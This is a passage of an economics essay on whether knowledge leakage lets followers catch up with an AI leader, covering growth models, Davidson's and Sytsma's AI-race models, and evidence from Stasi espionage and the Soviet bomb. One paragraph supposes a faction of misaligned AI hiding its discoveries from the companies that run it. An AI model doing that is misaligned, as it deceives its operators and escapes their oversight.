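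The 22 out of 27 is less impressive than it looks, because Benhabib and Spiegel derived the threshold from the same growth records they compared it with. They said it was not a formal test. The evidence for the logistic model also weakened when they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, and they could no longer rule out a shape parameter of zero. Productivity also falls for many reasons besides a failure to learn. Mozambique and Nicaragua, two of the five countries with the worst records, fought civil wars during the period. The study gives some support to the idea that a follower can be too far behind to benefit from leakage, but it can't show where that point would lie for AI developers.

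### Knowledge that stays at home

The growth models above leave out the feedback from knowledge into further research. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman included it in their book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy* (1991).

Whether a lead lasts depends on who can use the knowledge researchers have accumulated. If it stays within national borders, the country with the head start can do research more cheaply, so it does more of it and often extends its lead. Even a temporary research subsidy can then have permanent effects, by helping a country get ahead. If researchers everywhere can draw on the same knowledge, a head start gives no lasting advantage, and long-run success depends on other things, such as how many skilled workers a country has. Yudkowsky's explanation of why no country has pulled far ahead of the others is, in effect, that the world is closer to this second case.

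The evidence puts real economies somewhere in between. In one study that Benhabib and Spiegel reviewed, David Coe and Helpman found that research abroad raises productivity at home. In another, Ishaq Nadiri and Seongjun Kim found that American productivity depended mostly on American research, while foreign research mattered more for Italy and Canada. That is roughly what one would expect of a leader and two followers, but the United States would also rely more on its own research simply because it is much larger.

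### When rivals choose how hard to work

Leakage also changes how much research rivals want to do. Economists study this with step-by-step models, in which two firms compete in an industry and each success moves a firm one step up a technology ladder. Each firm chooses its research spending based on how far ahead or behind it is.

Whether the leader or the follower tries harder depends on what each stands to gain. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) found several effects, but overall the race tends to move toward whichever gap gives the two firms greater combined profits. Suppose two firms each earn 40 when level, but a firm with a clear lead earns 130 and its rival nothing. A firm that is slightly ahead then has 90 at stake, and its rival only 40, so the leader will usually spend more and the gap will tend to grow. If they would earn 70 each when level,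 the leader has 60 at stake and the follower 70, so the gap will tend to close. AI developers that have to cut prices whenever a rival draws level are closer to the first case.

Imitation can both weaken and strengthen the incentive to innovate. A leader has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rival will soon copy, but when rivals are level, each has a strong reason to pull ahead. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues (2001) found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because firms spend more time level, but too much slows it down.

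Leakage can also discourage the follower from doing research. Acemoglu and Akcigit's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012) models leakage as the chance per year that the leader's patent expires, which lets the follower copy everything and draw level. In the simplest version of the model, the largest possible lead is two steps and the cost of research is proportional to the rate of success. An extra 0.1 of leakage a year then lowers a one-step leader's rate of success by 0.1, but it lowers the rate of a follower one step behind by 0.3. The follower can wait for a free copy, and any lead it might win later would be worth less. It gains 0.1 a year from leakage and loses 0.3 from doing less research, so it draws level less often. The exact numbers depend on the cost assumption, but they show that a follower's research can't be treated as fixed when leakage changes.

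Acemoglu and Akcigit's fuller simulations gave a less extreme result. In one of them, followers close the gap one step at a time and patents last 50 years on average. Only 2% of industries are neck and neck, and 8% have a gap of at most two steps. When patents last nine years instead, which lets more knowledge leak to rivals, these shares rise to 16% and 49%, but annual growth falls from 2.5% to 2.3%.

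Growth also depends on which leads leak. Acemoglu and Akcigit ran another simulation in which one success lets a follower close the whole gap. The best policy for consumers let one-step leads leak after an average of about 17 months and two-step leads after about 12 years, and it protected all larger leads completely. Annual growth rose from 1.86% to 2.04%, because firms with small leads worked harder to make them large enough to be protected. An AI developer that expects its secrets to become safer as it pulls ahead, for instance because its AI can take over security work, would have a similar reason to hurry.

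Leaders in these models usually slow down as they pull away, because each further step adds less profit than the one before. In Acemoglu and Akcigit's simulations, each step improves technology by 5%, and a leader's profit is about 5% of its industry's sales when it is one step ahead, 39% at ten steps and 62% at twenty. An AI leader may slow less than this, for two reasons. First, if a large enough lead offers a decisive strategic advantage, the reward rises sharply at the end instead of levelling off. Second, a firm's technology never helps it do research in these simulations, so its hundredth step takes as many researchers as its first. The models therefore leave out the feedback that makes a growing AI lead plausible.

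### Did less leakage widen the gaps between American firms?

In recent decades, American industries have become more concentrated, and firms enter and leave them less often. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates think a decline in leakage from the best firms to the rest is a major cause. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (2021) uses a step-by-step model to separate the effects of this decline. When leakage falls, more industries end up with a wide gap between leader and follower, and firms change how much research they do at any given gap.

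Leaders may benefit at first when less knowledge leaks to rivals. But followers that can't learn from a leader put less pressure on it, and the leader eventually has less reason to innovate (Akcigit and Ates, 2020). Followers also become discouraged as the gap widens, because their chances of catching up shrink (Akcigit, Ates and Craig Chikis, *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, Economic Innovation Group, 2023). Less leakage can therefore produce both wide leads and slow growth.

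Akcigit and Ates fitted a model to the American economy in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023) to find out how much of the change the decline in leakage explains. They varied several possible causes, including corporate taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm, and compared how the economy would have developed under each. The decline in leakage had the largest effect, and they conclude that it could explain most of the trends.

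Akcigit and Ates inferred this from a model, much as Gan inferred a leakage rate of 10.6% a month. They did not observe particular followers missing out on knowledge and then falling behind. They did find some supporting evidence in patents, which have become more concentrated among the firms that already own the most. Those firms could be using patents to block their rivals, but they might also have become better at research.

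Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argued that falling interest rates encourage leaders to invest more than followers. In their model, which is also step-by-step, this widens the gap without any change in leakage. Other economists have attributed the shortage of new firms to slower growth in the number of workers. In *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023) reproduced most of the trends with a different kind of model, which simulates many individual firms, and they also explained the trends by gaps in knowledge. Their result makes it less likely that Akcigit and Ates's finding is an accident of one model's design, but it doesn't rule out the other causes. Leads in the United States plausibly grew because leakage slowed, but the size of the effect is still in dispute.

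### Leakage in recent models of AI races

Some economic models of AI races include leakage, such as Burtsev's and Gan's from 2026, but the baseline model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) does not. In that model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does, but every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends all profits.

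Fudenberg and Koh asked how far such firms would go before stopping. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival stood still. If they find out very slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too. Information about a rival's decisions is central to the model, but information about its technology plays no part, so a firm's technology stays where it was when it stopped, even if its rival continues.

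Adding leakage to the model would probably make stopping more attractive. A firm that stopped its research would still receive some of its rival's later discoveries, and the rival would keep less of the advantage it gained by continuing. The risk of disaster in the model depends only on the most advanced technology, so helping the follower catch up would not increase that risk. It would increase the risk if a follower with leaked technology could also cause a disaster.

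## Can a lead grow even while knowledge leaks?

An economy can pull ahead of its rivals because of its size, even if its technology is no better than theirs. This has rarely happened in recent history, because countries have grown roughly exponentially. If one country has eight times the output of another and both grow by 3% a year, the first will still have eight times as much a century later. Tom Davidson, who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. By AGI he meant AI that automates both mental and physical work. A country with AGI could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

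### Growth that speeds up with size

Davidson illustrated the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the equation can only describe a period before growth runs into some limit.

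Suppose the leader's output is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the leader is roughly 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same superexponential growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's. This applies Kokotajlo's analogy of the two accelerating cars to whole economies.

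Davidson's equation doesn't include leakage. One can add it by letting the follower also close a fixed share of the gap each year. In the table, the leader starts at 150 and the follower at 100, and k is set so that the leader initially grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output ÷ follower's, no leakage | The same, if 5% of the gap leaks each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
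| 15 | 5.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 12% | 3 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 30% | 6 | 1.6 |
| 33 | 300% | 51 | 5.5 |

With leakage, the ratio falls for about 18 years. It then rises because the growth the follower produces by itself has passed 5% a year, the point in this model where acceleration starts to outweigh leakage. A fixed leakage rate delays the divergence and makes it much smaller at any given date, but doesn't prevent it.

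### Would leakage speed up too?

The leakage rate may not stay fixed while everything else accelerates. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated this in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Kokotajlo argued that even if the leader's progress were 100 times faster, human engineers would need about as long as ever to take apart a new product and copy it, so the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson replied that copying is designing with extra clues, so anything that makes design 100 times faster should speed up copying about as much.

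They had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo agreed that leakage might become almost 100 times faster between countries with equally capable AI, but he had been thinking of a leader with superintelligent AI and followers without it. A follower whose AI is six months out of date would fall somewhere between these cases. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, such a follower might be too far behind to keep up by reverse engineering.

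This disagreement affects whether the lead can grow without limit. Suppose the leakage rate in Davidson's model is always half the leader's growth rate, instead of a constant 5%. The leader's economy then settles at twice the size of the follower's, however fast growth becomes. If the leakage rate is at least as high as the leader's growth rate, the follower catches up. So superexponential growth produces an unlimited lead only if leakage doesn't accelerate along with it.

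### How long can the acceleration last?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argued that growth like Davidson's is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He focused on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI helping to build better AI takes. Growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expected a superexponential phase to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further. He still thought such a phase would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

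Ord also described a milder kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises by a constant percentage and output never becomes infinite. Leakage is much more likely to close the gap under this kind of growth. If growth rates rise by 20% every year, for example from 10% to 12% to 14.4%, a leakage rate above 20% a year permanently closes the proportional gap between equal rivals. In Davidson's equation, the percentage by which the growth rate rises gets larger every year and eventually exceeds any fixed leakage rate.

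A follower can also fall further behind for decades even if it eventually receives everything the leader did. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) modelled a poorer economy that gets the same boost to growth from AI as the richest economies, but 10 years later, and compared it with an identical economy that gets the boost immediately. In his central scenario, the boost rises over 15 years to 16 percentage points of extra annual growth. The income gap between the two economies widens for 25 years, until both are growing equally fast, and then stays at a factor of 4.95 because nothing in the model closes it.

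Latham-Proença attributed the 10-year delay to expensive machines, low wages that make automation less profitable, and missing inputs such as reliable electricity. Publishing every blueprint would not remove these obstacles, so a high leakage rate would do little to help this follower.

### Why a leader would need half the world's output

Countries that trade with one another grow together, which weakens the advantage of being the largest. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries could trade among themselves as a bloc with 75% of output, and under Davidson's equation that bloc would grow faster. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

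Davidson doubted that a country with 25% of world output could get above half through trade. If negotiations broke down, its share would shrink towards zero, so it could not demand much. But he thought a lead in AI might raise the American share far enough. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. A similar eightfold increase would change the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 72% of the total. This comparison is weak, since Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far below half. A bloc could get above half more easily, because the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than that.

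Leaving the world's trading system would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. He imagined that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover.

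Davidson found leakage the most convincing objection. Advanced AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. In his example, AI systems instruct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, which others could then study there. He tentatively concluded that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

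However, a leader might not need to keep its knowledge secret for long if it can quickly use it to build things that don't leak, such as factories and robots. Davidson considered a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before leakage lets its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months and could stay ahead even after its methods had leaked. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives. He later found it more plausible, since the company's AI could improve a great deal before its rivals caught up.

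### Three gaps that feed one another

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, built a model in which a leader can pull away without superexponential growth in AI research and even though its technology keeps leaking. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, followed three gaps between a leading bloc of countries and a follower:

- **technology**, or how capable each bloc's AI is;
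- **deployment**, or how much of that AI is at work in the economy;
- **hardware**, or how much computing infrastructure is available to run it.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead, and a gap of 2.3 means that it is ahead by a factor of 10. The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. Once that has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the technology and deployment gaps change each year as follows:

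change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The parameter λx (lambda-x) is the rate at which a technology gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. If λx is negative, diffusion has the stronger effect and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, it would halve about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up further AI progress by more than diffusion helps the follower, and the gap grows. λx therefore combines two forces that Gan kept separate, the follower's learning from the leader and the effect of capability on research. Faster leakage lowers λx, but one can't infer the leakage rate from λx alone.

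β (beta) and ρ (rho) connect the gaps. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, for example by collecting customer data, and ρ measures how much use grows when AI improves. λz is the deployment equivalent of λx. Sytsma assumed that it is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader's market eventually fills up.

When λx is also negative, both gaps would close if they were separate. But together they grow if

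βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma called the development flywheel, the loop in which use improves AI and better AI leads to more use. The right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the gaps.

### A flywheel that outruns leakage

In Sytsma's flywheel scenario, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop's strength is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the strength of the forces opposing it is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

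Suppose the leader is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, so each gap is about 0.1. Leakage narrows the technology gap at a rate of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, while learning from deployment widens it by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 a year. The gap therefore starts to grow by 0.07 a year, or 70% of its size. If hardware never ran short, the 10% lead would become about 22% after one year, 50% after two and a factor of 5 after four. To stop this through leakage alone, λx would have to be below about −4, which means technology gaps would halve every two months if deployment added nothing to them.

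In practice, the leader would soon run out of chips and data centres to deploy its AI on. Its lead in deployment is then limited by its lead in hardware, but the gap can still grow by another route. The leader earns more, spends some of the extra income on hardware, deploys more AI and learns more from it. Write μ (mu) for how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware gap, and λh for the rate at which hardware gaps close by themselves. If investment also responds quickly to higher productivity, the gap grows when

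βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Sytsma called this the hardware-reinvestment moat. The table applies both conditions to three of his scenarios. In each, λx, λz and λh are equal.

| Scenario | λx, λz, λh | β | ρ | μ | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.063, gap closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, gap closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.023, gap grows | 0.010 < 0.015, gap closes |
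| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, gap grows | 0.09 > 0.02, gap grows |

In the stable-gap scenario, technology leaks more slowly than in the flywheel scenario, but the lead eventually closes because learning from deployment is weaker and hardware is scarce. In the flywheel scenario, scarce hardware slows the growth of the gap from about 70% a year to 15%. Leakage would then only need to halve technology gaps every nine months, instead of every two, to stop the growth. That is still far faster than any leakage Sytsma simulated.

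### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. λx ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, λz from −0.36 to −0.09, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half.

About 20% of the runs converged, regardless of the length of the head start. In 2,024 runs, just over half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, that takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. The remaining runs, more than a quarter, counted as diverging, but the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made 100-fold leads more common. With quick investment, extending it from 3 to 24 months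 raised their share of runs from 46% to 62%.

Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold lead, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel for 2. In a blog post about *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reported that the median time to a 100-fold lead was about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without one.

He also tested whether a follower could still prevent such a lead after the leader had become five times as rich. The strongest package of measures slowed the leader's research, weakened its learning from deployment and restricted its hardware. It prevented a 100-fold lead within 20 years in 93% of cases where λx was negative, but in only 12% of cases where it was positive. The medium version lowered λx by just 0.04, a small change given that λx ranged as high as 0.50. A modest increase in leakage at that stage would probably help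 about as little, since it would also act through λx.

### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

The 96% figure partly reflects the range Sytsma chose for λx. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx. Given his other ranges, all of those runs must diverge. The runs that converged therefore all came from the other 1,500 or so, more than half of which converged. Only about 5% of those 1,500 runs led to a 100-fold gap, compared with 78% of the runs with a positive λx. If Sytsma had sampled only negative values, he would have found that most runs converged and extreme leads were rare.

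The upper end of the range also depends on a guess about leakage. Sytsma assumed that automated research would quadruple the leader's rate of software progress, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of its technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after diffusion and imitation. Software currently improves by about 1.4 a year on the model's logarithmic scale, so quadrupling that rate adds another 4.2. Half of that is 2.1, and a quarter of 2.1 gives the upper end of about 0.5. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the upper end would be about 0.1, and roughly a quarter of the range would be positive instead of five eighths. No historical precedent supports either fraction, and Sytsma acknowledged that the upper bound is much less certain than the lower one.

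Another problem is that this calculation estimates how much a fourfold speed-up would add to the technology gap each year, while λx is supposed to measure how much the gap grows in proportion to its current size. The two are equal only if the leader is already about 2.7 times as capable as its rival. A constant speed-up would widen the gap steadily rather than ever faster, so the simulations may overstate how explosive automated research would be.

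The lower end of the range may understate leakage. Sytsma based it on how quickly research loses its economic value, usually put at about 15% a year, and doubled that to allow for faster diffusion of AI. Even at −0.30, a technology gap left to itself takes more than two years to halve. Gan's leakage rate of 10.6% a month would halve it in about six and a half months if the follower otherwise kept pace. With λz at the middle of its range and enough hardware, a λx of −0.30 stops the flywheel for about 25% of the possible combinations of β and ρ. Gan's rate, roughly −1.3 a year, would stop it for about 64% of them.

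The prediction of unlimited leads also assumes that λx stays the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma noted that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but stay finite. The Nelson–Phelps model, where leads always settle, has this feature. Suppose λx would be 0.5 without leakage, and the follower also learns from the leader as in that model, at a leakage rate of 0.1 a year. Ignoring deployment, the lead settles when the leader is about 14 times as capable. At a leakage rate of 0.25, it settles at 3.5 times, and at 0.5 or above it closes. Leakage would then determine the size of the lead even where AI research feeds itself. But if followers learn less as they fall behind, as in the logistic model, the lead could again grow without limit.

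The model also assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue their operators' goals and remain under human control. This limits what it can show about rival factions of misaligned AI. Such a faction might hide its discoveries from the companies that run it, and it would not automatically have customers, income or chips. Better AI could still speed up a faction's AI research, but the feedback loops through deployment and hardware might not work.

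Sytsma's model suggests that, for blocs of countries, leakage alone does not decide whether a lead grows. Leakage helps determine whether λx is positive, and nearly all of the extreme leads came from runs with a positive λx. But a leader that learns quickly from its customers, or can buy far more chips than its rivals, may pull away even if its technology leaks fast enough that the gap would otherwise close. Predicting the outcome therefore requires estimates of β, ρ and μ as well as the leakage rate. Sytsma found no historical precedent for β or ρ, so he let both vary from no effect to a dominant one.

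## How fast did secrets leak between rivals before AI?

Gan chose his leakage rate to make a model fit its targets, and Sytsma's range rested partly on a guess. Economists and historians have measured past leakage, but none of their measurements is exactly the leakage rate these models use. Most are measurements of delays, which range from less than a year to more than a century. Much of this variation arises because learning how a technology works takes far less time than putting it to use.

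### What companies learn about their rivals

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly companies' technical secrets reach their competitors, using data from 100 American firms. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally reached rivals within about a year. Rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months on average, so they would often have known about a three-year project before it was half finished. The figure for detailed information is the better measure of leakage, because knowing a rival's plans doesn't enable a firm to copy the result.

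Some of this information spreads through conversation. Von Hippel (1988) explained in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often need know-how that is too specialised to appear in any publication. They can spend time and money developing it themselves or ask someone who already has it. The people most likely to have it often work for competing firms.

If every secret has the same chance of leaking each month and lasts 12 months on average, that chance is 1/12, or about 8%. This is close to the 10.6% that Gan needed for his model, at which a secret would last a little over nine months. But a firm that understands a rival's product may still be unable to make it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cited studies finding that aircraft and semiconductor companies profited from their inventions mainly by being first and by improving production with experience. A competitor that had worked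 out the design of a new chip would still have lacked that experience. So 8% a month is probably too high an estimate of how fast the ability to make a product leaks.

Mansfield's figures also rely on what firms believed about leaks. A company can't easily observe what its rivals know, so it may never notice a successful theft, or it may mistake a rival's independent discovery for a leak. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the true delay could have been longer or shorter than a year.

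Citations provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan used them in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). When one firm cited another's scientific papers, the most common lag was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for the same firms' technology. These lags overstate how long researchers take to hear about an idea, because a citation appears only after they have used the idea and published the result. But the papers were public from the start, so the 3.3-year lag shows that knowledge takes time to turn into new work even when it isn't secret.

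### What East Germany gained from spying

The best evidence on theft comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the technical information its informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much East German industry benefited from the information.

Glitz and Meyersson (2017) described the records in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Between 1968 and 1989, the Stasi logged 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, recording the date, source and a few keywords for each item. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match items to 16 industries. More than 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics.

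They then tested whether West Germany's productivity lead in an industry shrank more after heavy spying. They compared the information that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They controlled for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries at once, patent applications and the initial gap. In the 2017 version, one standard deviation more information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

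This estimate could be misleading if the Stasi spied hardest in industries that planners already expected to catch up or fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson checked for this in two ways. First, they used only the variation in spying that they could predict from informants already active in 1970, because the Stasi had placed these people before it knew its later priorities. The estimated effect rose by about a third. Second, they used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans, such as retirement. The estimated effect was then about two and a half times the original. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the original estimate may be accurate, but there was no sign that it was too high.

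They also checked whether East German spying appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. East Germany didn't share what it stole with those countries, so its spying should not have helped them, and it didn't appear to help any of the 18.

Glitz and Meyersson estimated in the 2020 version of their paper that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 version put the effect at about 6%, so its size is less certain than its direction. Even with the spying, West German industry was nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989. In computers and electronics, the West's lead grew from 4.8 times East German productivity in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, although this industry received more stolen information than any other. The 2017 version estimated that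 the lead would have reached 6.6 times without that information.

These results imply that spying closed roughly 2.4% of the average gap each year, or 0.2% a month. The average industry received about 1.5 items per million euros of output every three years. Each of these narrowed the gap by 0.049 on a logarithmic scale, or 0.075 in total, which is 0.025 a year. The average gap was 1.03 on the same scale. With Glitz and Meyersson's separate estimate for East German productivity growth, the rate falls to about 0.1% a month. Both calculations assume that the first item had the same effect as an additional one.

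These rates are 50 to 100 times lower than Gan's. They cover only one channel of leakage, and they measure factory output rather than what companies knew, which is what Mansfield measured. A stolen document had no effect on productivity until an East German factory used it, and Western export controls made it hard to buy the equipment needed to do so.

### Which secrets helped, and what they displaced

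Most of the stolen information was probably useless. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded items by value and rated only 2.8% of them "very valuable". In the 2017 estimates, a "very valuable" item narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as an average item. Items rated "valuable" or "average value" had no detectable effect. Low-value items also seemed to help, so the grades were imperfect, but the result suggests that a few important secrets matter much more than the total number stolen.

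Spying was also most effective where East Germany was already close to the West. An item had about 12 times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest. In the largest-gap quarter, Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish the effect from zero. They attributed this pattern to absorptive capacity. It fits the logistic model, in which distant followers struggle to learn, better than the Nelson–Phelps model, in which they gain the most.

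Theft partly replaced East Germany's own research. There were no consistent figures for research spending, so Glitz and Meyersson used patent applications as a proxy. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced applications over the next three years by about half of the East German average. In their simulation, the lost research cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain from spying. But patents are a crude measure of research, and the link between patents and later productivity was weak in their data.

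The historian Kristie Macrakis viewed the programme less favourably. East German engineers successfully copied the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, but spying "hit a wall" when the country tried to produce advanced memory chips, as OODA Loop reported. In November 1986, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. Informants delivered them between May and September 1988, starting 18 months after the request, and East Germany still had to learn to manufacture the chip. Meyersson also described espionage as a way to keep up, not to become a world leader.

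### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949. By then, Soviet spies had obtained closely guarded secrets about the bomb.

Some of these secrets reached Moscow quickly. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian described a British report of July 1941 that concluded a uranium bomb was possible. A Soviet agent had passed it to Moscow by October. Nobody acted on it, because German troops were approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Igor Kurchatov, who became scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, first saw the report about a year after it reached Moscow.

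Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, gave the Soviets the most valuable information. He explained how to detonate a bomb by implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the nuclear material. He also gave them a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) article on Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Fuchs told them about a property of plutonium that they could not have measured, because they had no plutonium. Their first bomb largely copied the American design.

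The Americans did not know how much information had leaked. Fuchs signed a confession in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Historians identified another spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*). A heavily guarded military project missed these leaks, so the companies in Mansfield's survey probably missed some too.

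Estimates of the time saved are vague. Holloway thought the stolen secrets saved months or even years, while the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years. If two years is right, spying cut the lag by a third, from six years to four. American forecasts from the time are little help in checking this. Scientists who studied the question in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb around 1951, but in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970 (Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*).

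A complete design could not have saved much more time, because the Soviet Union lacked the materials to build it. In 1945 it did not know where it would find enough uranium. Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov believed this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. According to official figures, the project employed over 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and the project produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

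The Soviet Union also needed its own physicists. Holloway emphasised that its existing physics community was strong enough to make sense of the intelligence and could have built a bomb without it, only more slowly. To protect its sources, the project hid the stolen documents from most of its scientists, who had to work out many of the results again. In 1948, Fuchs passed on an American concept for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study such a weapon and showed the stolen concept to only one. The design that the Soviets tested in 1953 came from Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the other group.

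### Learning of a technology and using it

Steamships were not kept secret, yet many countries took more than a century to adopt them. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

In a draft paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) had no records of when each technology arrived in a country, so they inferred the date from the growth of its use, which is fast at first and then slows. This gave plausible and precise dates for about two thirds of the cases with enough data. Half of the countries took roughly a century or longer to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The average lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

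Even after a technology arrives, it may take decades to become common. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) therefore separately estimates how long a technology takes to reach a country and how intensively the country then uses it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applies this approach to 31 technologies. The internet took an average of 6 years to reach countries, but developing economies then used it only about 44% as intensively as advanced ones. Cars took 39 years to arrive, and developing economies used them 24% as intensively. Fourth-generation mobile networks took only 2 years, and developing economies used them more intensively than advanced ones.

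*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, comes closest to measuring how fast such gaps close. For a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year. At that rate, a gap halves in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies invented since 1925 as for older ones. But a country can catch up in its use of telephones by becoming richer and buying more of them, so this isn't a leakage rate either.

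### From historical delays to leakage rates

The table gives a monthly rate only where the conversion is defensible.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Rough monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Time until rivals know how a product or process works | About 1 year | 8% of secrets |
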